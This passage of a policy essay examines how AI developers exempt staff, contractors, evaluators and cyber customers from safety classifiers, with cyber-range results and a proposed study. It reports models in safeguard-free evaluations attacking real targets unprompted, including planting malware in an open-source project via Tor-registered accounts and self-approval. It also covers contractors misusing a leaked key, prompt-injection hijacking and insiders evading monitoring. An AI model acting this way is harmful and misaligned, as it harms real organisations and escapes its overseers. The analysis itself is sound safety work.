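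An end date would also have helped. If the flag had been set to expire after 90 days, the classifiers would have come back on in August 2025 unless someone renewed it. Assuming steady traffic, about 36 million exchanges would have gone unchecked instead of 133 million. Anyone renewing the flag would also have had to ask why the contractors needed it.

### The contractors' key to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, then used it on models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Project Glasswing's members used. When accessed this way, it had no biology classifiers set to block content.

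The route was open for several weeks, and the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors didn't get model weights or customer data, and didn't breach Anthropic's core network. According to thezvi, Anthropic checked the logs and considered the risk low. He thought the key was unlikely to have been used for biological weapons and worried more that someone might have trained another model on Mythos Preview's answers.

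Anthropic responded quickly after an outsider alerted it to the problem, which it had not found itself. Around the same time, the company was carefully choosing Project Glasswing's members, while contractors screened only by a vendor could use the same model. Stricter customer vetting wouldn't have prevented this, because the contractors never applied to be customers.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators have the strongest case for an exemption, because much of their work is impossible with the safeguards on. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic gave safety testing as its example of when it might adjust safeguards. thezvi concludes from the Risk Report that the UK AI Security Institute is much more effective at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods.

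But a model can cause harm even when its evaluator has good intentions. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with live internet access and their usual safeguards removed. ai.rud.is reports that in ten of those runs, a model acted against real targets without being told to. Of the 19 separate actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute called this "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations".

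In the most serious case, the model tried to plant malware in an open-source project. It searched for its target by keyword and picked the wrong project, then registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. It hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix, submitted it, and used a second account to approve the change.

These numbers don't show that Mythos 5 is more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, because ai.rud.is doesn't report how many of the runs used each model. They also don't show whether the usual classifiers would have stopped the attacks. Anthropic hadn't yet seen the transcripts when it published its Risk Report, but it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models to "low", even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

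Anthropic has had similar trouble. thezvi notes that in one of the company's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

The most important control for an evaluator is containment, which means running the model where it can reach only the test. An identity check or a statement of purpose would not have prevented the reported incidents. If a test needs the internet, the evaluator could allow access only to listed addresses and have someone watch the run with the power to stop it. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, explaining that the incidents had taken place in environments run by others.

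### The four groups compared

The table compares Anthropic's arrangements for these groups in 2026. The last column gives its cyber program's rules in early December. Anthropic may have internal rules or contracts that cover the points marked "unknown".

| | Staff | Human-feedback contractors | Outside evaluators | Cyber customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Unknown | By the vendor; often weak before April 2026 | Unknown | Photo ID for the applicant; employer vets other users |
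| Stated purpose | Unknown; apparently none for the flag | None for the accidental exemption | Testing models or safeguards | Described in the application |
| Approver | Unknown | Nobody; a flag applied it | Unknown | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access |
| Task limits | Unknown | Assigned work, but most could ask anything | Best practices for some testers; details unknown | Set by tier, with some activities always banned |
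| Monitoring | Partial; sampled, and some employees not covered | No classifier logs until April 2026; current rules unknown | Unknown | Conversations kept by default; automated scans and human review of flags |
| Expiry | Unknown | Unknown; the accidental exemption had no working end date | Unknown | No published end date |
| Revocation | Unknown | Unknown; Anthropic closed the stolen key's route the day it learned of it | Unknown | At Anthropic's sole discretion |

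The published rules are most complete for customers, partly because customers need to know how to apply. Anthropic has less reason to publish its instructions to employees, and some secrecy about monitoring is sensible. But it could publish who approves staff exemptions and how long they last without helping anyone evade monitoring.

No group's exemption has a published end date. The risk is greater with staff than with customers, because people change teams more often than companies change their line of business. A researcher who moves from biology to an unrelated team may keep an exemption that everyone has forgotten.

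### Should staff face the same checks as customers?

An employer normally knows far more about its staff than it could learn from an application form, because it has interviewed them, spoken to their referees and seen their work over months or years. A manager may notice when someone behaves oddly, and the company can dismiss them or take back their laptop the same day. The company has much less power over a customer's employee in another country.

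Developers can also set security requirements for their staff. Anthropic's include approved devices, hardware security keys, software restrictions and hourly logins for people with privileged cloud access, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic uses these measures to protect its model weights, but they also make it harder for a thief to use an employee's exemption. Among cyber customers, only those in the higher tiers have to meet comparable requirements.

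Staff also need unblocked answers for safety work. Someone who builds a biology classifier has to know what the model would write without the classifier and produce examples of what the classifier should catch. This appears to be routine, judging by the 757 flagged transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. If every test required a week's review, the developer would test less, and its classifiers would probably be worse for everyone else.

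Staff can use models that no customer has. In the Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which it planned to use only internally and considered somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of finding the causes of past research problems at Anthropic, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The test doesn't measure help with weapons, but a stronger general model is likely to be more useful to a malicious employee too. As a precaution, Anthropic first deployed Model 2 in the parts of the company with better controls.

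Employees may also know how to avoid detection. Anthropic left the simplest ways of disabling its monitoring out of the public report, but the people who build and use the monitoring system could already know them, while a customer would have to guess. The company's decision to leave sophisticated insiders out of its security standard suggests that it takes this problem seriously but hasn't solved it.

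An honest employee can also be a risk, because an outsider might take control of the employee's agent through prompt injection, the hidden instructions described earlier. If the agent had a classifier exemption and broad internet access, it could in theory do biological work for the outsider.

Anthropic considers serious weapons help by this route extremely unlikely, and ai.rud.is calls Anthropic's economic argument for this the most interesting. The argument is that anyone who could reliably hijack such agents could also use them for ordinary work without paying, and many people would like free access to a strong model. As far as Anthropic knows, nobody has built a significant operation of this kind, so it is probably hard to do.

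The argument has some force, but the cases described earlier show that criminals already get free access by stealing API keys, and they may not have bothered with prompt injection because stealing keys is easier. A weapon-maker also wouldn't need a reliable operation serving thousands of customers, only enough successful attempts on one exempt agent.

#### The same procedure or the same protection

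Two groups can go through identical procedures and pose very different risks. A company would learn almost nothing by making an employee of three years photograph a passport for Persona, but it would learn something useful by asking why the employee needs a model without biology classifiers, and for how long, because the employment checks never covered that.

The reverse also holds, since a lighter procedure can give the public equal or better protection if the developer makes up for it elsewhere. Take the earlier illustration, where about one exempt customer in 2,250 was malicious, an exemption without monitoring multiplied the harm from a malicious user by ten, and good monitoring cut that to two. As before, *h* is the expected harm from one malicious user behind full safeguards. Now suppose that only one employee in 10,000 is malicious:

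| Exempt person | Harm multiplied by | Expected harm added per person |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, monitored | 2 | 0.00045*h* |
| Employee with the same model, not monitored | 10 | 0.0009*h* |
| Employee with the same model, monitored | 2 | 0.0001*h* |
| Employee with a model twice as dangerous, monitored | 4 | 0.0003*h* |
| Employee with a model twice as dangerous, not monitored | 20 | 0.0019*h* |

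In this example, the average employee is more than four times as trustworthy as the average customer but adds twice as much risk when nobody monitors the employee's work. With the same monitoring, the employee is safer than the customer, even with a much stronger model. The real figures are unknown, and an insider who can switch off the monitor counts as unmonitored whatever the policy says. Still, the example suggests that for staff, complete logs that the user can't disable would probably do more good than a longer application form.

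Anthropic has overseen its cyber customers more strictly than its own employees. It keeps those customers' conversations by default but, as of July 2026, didn't monitor all of its employees' work.

The contractors got the exemption that Anthropic intended for its own staff, but without the close supervision that might have justified it, and their vendors checked them less thoroughly than Anthropic checks many of its customers. Most contractors probably didn't need the exemption, since someone comparing two drafts of a cover letter can work with every biology classifier on. Anthropic could have limited the exemption to the red-teamers whose assignments required it and checked them itself.

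## Evidence on benefits, misuse and cost

The damage someone could do with an exemption depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. For cybersecurity, the best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had OpenAI's models try to break into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled.

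### The Zero Energy test

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test range that simulates a fictional company with separate Windows networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. The company signed or encrypted its internal traffic and ran software that monitored each machine for attacks. AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. AISI had planted a weakness in its earlier ranges for models to find, but it planted none in this one.

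Each model started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login for the company's Windows systems. AISI's only instruction was to take over the research network by obtaining the main administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
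| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Progress has been quick. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI range with weak defences, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

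The network was still easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. Nobody was monitoring it, so the models could work for many hours without a person or AI system responding to alerts. A mistake in the router's settings also let them disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected servers directly. AISI had intended them to break into the outer servers first. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, which may have helped the models because their goal was to steal one.

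Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category, "Elite". Both sets of tests show that GPT-6 Astra is much better at attacking than its predecessor, but they don't show that it can beat a network with alert defenders.

An exemption could help a user more or less than AISI's result suggests. Zorz reports that AISI pointed out that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. But Daybreak Red doesn't remove every safeguard, so a Red customer may get less help than AISI did. The test also doesn't show how far the models would have got with their safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that an exemption on a weaker model wouldn't have made this attack possible.

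### What Project Glasswing's members found

Anthropic chose about 50 initial partners for Project Glasswing because they build and maintain software that the internet and other essential services depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic picked organisations where an attack on the code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

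By 22 May, the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered high or critical in severity. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

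Anthropic hasn't published a matching total for how many of the partners' flaws outsiders confirmed or how many the partners fixed. Its public dashboard covers a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
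| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first. Only 1,862 of the confirmed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or bugs that nobody would fix, but Anthropic also says it has many real ones it hasn't had the capacity to report.

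Claude also seems to overrate the severity of its findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but he used Anthropic's records. If the partners' total relied on Claude's ratings and shrank by the same proportion, about 5,600 of the 10,000 flaws would remain, which is still a lot for six weeks' work.

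Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and its detailed ledger listed 202. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates. The number of patches is therefore a better measure of the benefit than the number of findings, although a patch protects only the users who install it.

There is less evidence for OpenAI's partners. OpenAI's own researchers found the two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Cisco, one of the partners, has added Daybreak to its scanners, but that doesn't show how many flaws its customers fixed.

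### Was it the model or the exemption?

Glasswing's members got a stronger model and fewer restrictions at the same time, so their results can't show how much each contributed. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model, the looser safeguards and any changes in how Mozilla worked could all have contributed to the increase.

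The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Mozilla's figures are only partial evidence against his view, because they compare Mythos with an older Claude model, not with another company's best model.

Much defensive work needs no exemption. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool, customers used it with the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches on Anthropic's dashboard in November. Anthropic explains the difference by saying that the customers were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

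The exemption probably helps defenders more in proving that a flaw is dangerous than in finding it. In OpenAI's test of advanced security work, only models trained to refuse less completed most of the requests. Defenders need some of that work to decide which flaws to fix first or to check that a patch works.

Anthropic could separate the two effects fairly easily by having Fable and Mythos search the same code and comparing how many real flaws each one finds.

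### Missing program statistics

The companies say much more about what their models can do than about how their programs work in practice:

| Figure | Closest public information |
|---|---|
| Applications received | None on either company's cyber program page |
| Approvals | About 200 organisations in Project Glasswing by June; OpenAI's April plan to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
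| Refusals, and the reasons for them | None on either company's cyber program page |
| Legitimate requests blocked | Averages for all users, such as Fable 5's safeguards triggering in under 5% of sessions |
| Misuse by approved accounts | Anthropic's threat report describes misuse but doesn't identify which accounts, if any, were exempt |

An approval rate would be hard to interpret on its own. A program that approves 95% of applicants may attract mostly honest professionals, or it may have careless reviewers. The number of approved accounts the developer later suspended for misuse would help distinguish the two explanations, especially if the developer also reported how many accounts it had investigated.

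Even a report of no misuse would be limited evidence that none occurred, because a developer finds only the misuse that its monitoring can detect. Resold accounts, for example, could look like those of ordinary customers.

### When open-weight models catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't vet or monitor the users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 these models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI warned that these figures didn't predict whether open models would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

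If Epoch AI's gap between closed and open models holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, an open model should match it in about May or June 2027. That open model may also refuse very little. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

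Uren (2026) concluded that open-weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot. But a delay of six or seven months before open-weight models catch up is still useful if defenders can fix enough in that time, and each new generation of closed models starts another delay.

Open-source maintainers can't keep up with the flaws reported to them. Between late August and 2 November, Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629, or roughly 90 a month. At that pace, maintainers would patch about 600 more in six and a half months, but Anthropic had already sent them more than 4,000 reports of flaws not known to be patched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Funding and help with writing patches would probably benefit maintainers more than exempting another company would.

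Large software companies can fix vulnerabilities faster. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that big technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update by November. These companies can also shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits after the developers published the code for the fixes but before users received the update. Each exploit cost about $1,000.

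Anthropic advises organisations to tighten default settings, require multi-factor login and keep detailed logs, none of which depends on finding new flaws. This looks like good advice because, according to Martin, the attacks that the NCSC has reported since September exploited no new weaknesses. The attackers used open models and illegally resold access, so tighter vetting for exemptions would have stopped few of these attacks.

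Open models should also affect how strict each exemption needs to be. In the earlier harm calculation, *k* was the factor by which an exemption multiplied a malicious user's expected harm. Once an equally capable open model is available, that user gains little from the exemption, so *k* falls towards 1. A developer could then relax its rules for older models and keep the strictest checks for the newest. OpenAI's Blue tier already works somewhat like this, because it reduces refusals on older general models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra.

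Relaxing the rules for older models would be riskier in biology, which has no quick equivalent of a patch.

### Costs to people who wait or get refused

The documented cases are mostly individual accounts, such as Helton's blocked question about Git scripts and the users who lost Daybreak Blue through OpenAI's technical fault. They show that these problems occur, but not how common they are. The high refusal rates that Axios reported affected several developers' models, so a blocked defender couldn't always get around the problem by switching companies.

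These blocks add to a disadvantage defenders already face. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

The cost of waiting depends on the job. Suppose three people each wait two weeks for an exemption:

- A researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software loses little if the maintainers already have months of reports to work through.
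- A company that can fix its own code immediately leaves any flaws it would have found open for two more weeks.
- An analyst dealing with a break-in may get the exemption after the attacker has left with the data.

This is a good reason to review urgent defensive work first, as Anthropic in effect does with its two-day target for Defense Access. For biologists, a delay mostly means lost research time. A scientist with one of Anthropic's six-month grants for rare diseases would lose a third of the grant period by waiting two months for an exemption.

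Refused applicants can also switch to an open model. This limits the harm to them, since they would still have help, though they would be months behind. But the developer can't monitor what they do with an open model, so refusing a doubtful applicant doesn't always make the public safer.

### A study of the net effect

A fairer study would compare firms that have all passed the same vetting, with the developer choosing at random which start immediately and which wait eight weeks. Comparing approved users with rejected ones would be misleading, because the approved firms are probably more skilled and better funded. Many applicants already wait for a decision, so the study could use that delay, with an exception for anyone dealing with an attack.

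Both groups would use the same underlying model, one with the exemption and the other with standard safeguards. Any difference would then come from the exemption. The researchers would measure:

- **Patched flaws.** They would count only flaws that a maintainer had confirmed and fixed, and use the maintainer's severity rating instead of the model's.
- **Blocked legitimate work.** The classifier would keep running silently for the exempt firms, recording what it would have blocked. Independent experts would judge a sample of the blocks from both groups without knowing which firm made the request.
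- **Confirmed misuse.** Outside auditors would review logs from both groups, and follow up suspicious cases with the firm and the owner of the target system.

The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose the waiting firms patch three flaws each on average, the exempt firms patch four, and the standard deviation across firms is five. The researchers would need about 400 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

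The researchers would also have to account for firms affecting one another. If exempt firms flood a maintainer with reports, the maintainer may take longer to fix flaws that waiting firms reported, which would make the exemption look better than it is. The researchers could reduce this effect by assigning all firms that work on the same software to the same group. Some waiting firms would turn to open models, and the researchers should allow and record this because refused applicants do the same in reality.

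### Why the study would miss a catastrophe

The study would cover 400 exempt firms for eight weeks, or about 62 years of exempt use in total. Even if the auditors could detect all misuse and found none, the true rate could be as high as about 5% per firm per year, at the 95% confidence level.

Suppose that each year one exempt firm in 100,000 causes a disaster costing $1 billion. That adds an expected $10,000 of harm per firm per year, which could outweigh the value of the extra patches. But the study would have about a 0.06% chance of including such a disaster, so it would almost certainly show a benefit and no catastrophic harm. Someone might also save an exploit or a protocol during the study and use it to cause a disaster after the study ended.

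A larger group would help only a little. Even if Anthropic's review had ruled out misuse by all 50,000 of its contractors, the group would be too small to rule out a danger from one person in 100,000.

Developers therefore need other evidence about rare disasters. They can test their vetting with false applications and count near misses, such as an approved user who starts attacking unrelated targets. Tests like Zero Energy can show how much harm a malicious user might do. But someone still has to estimate how many such users there are, and a small change in that estimate could reverse the result.
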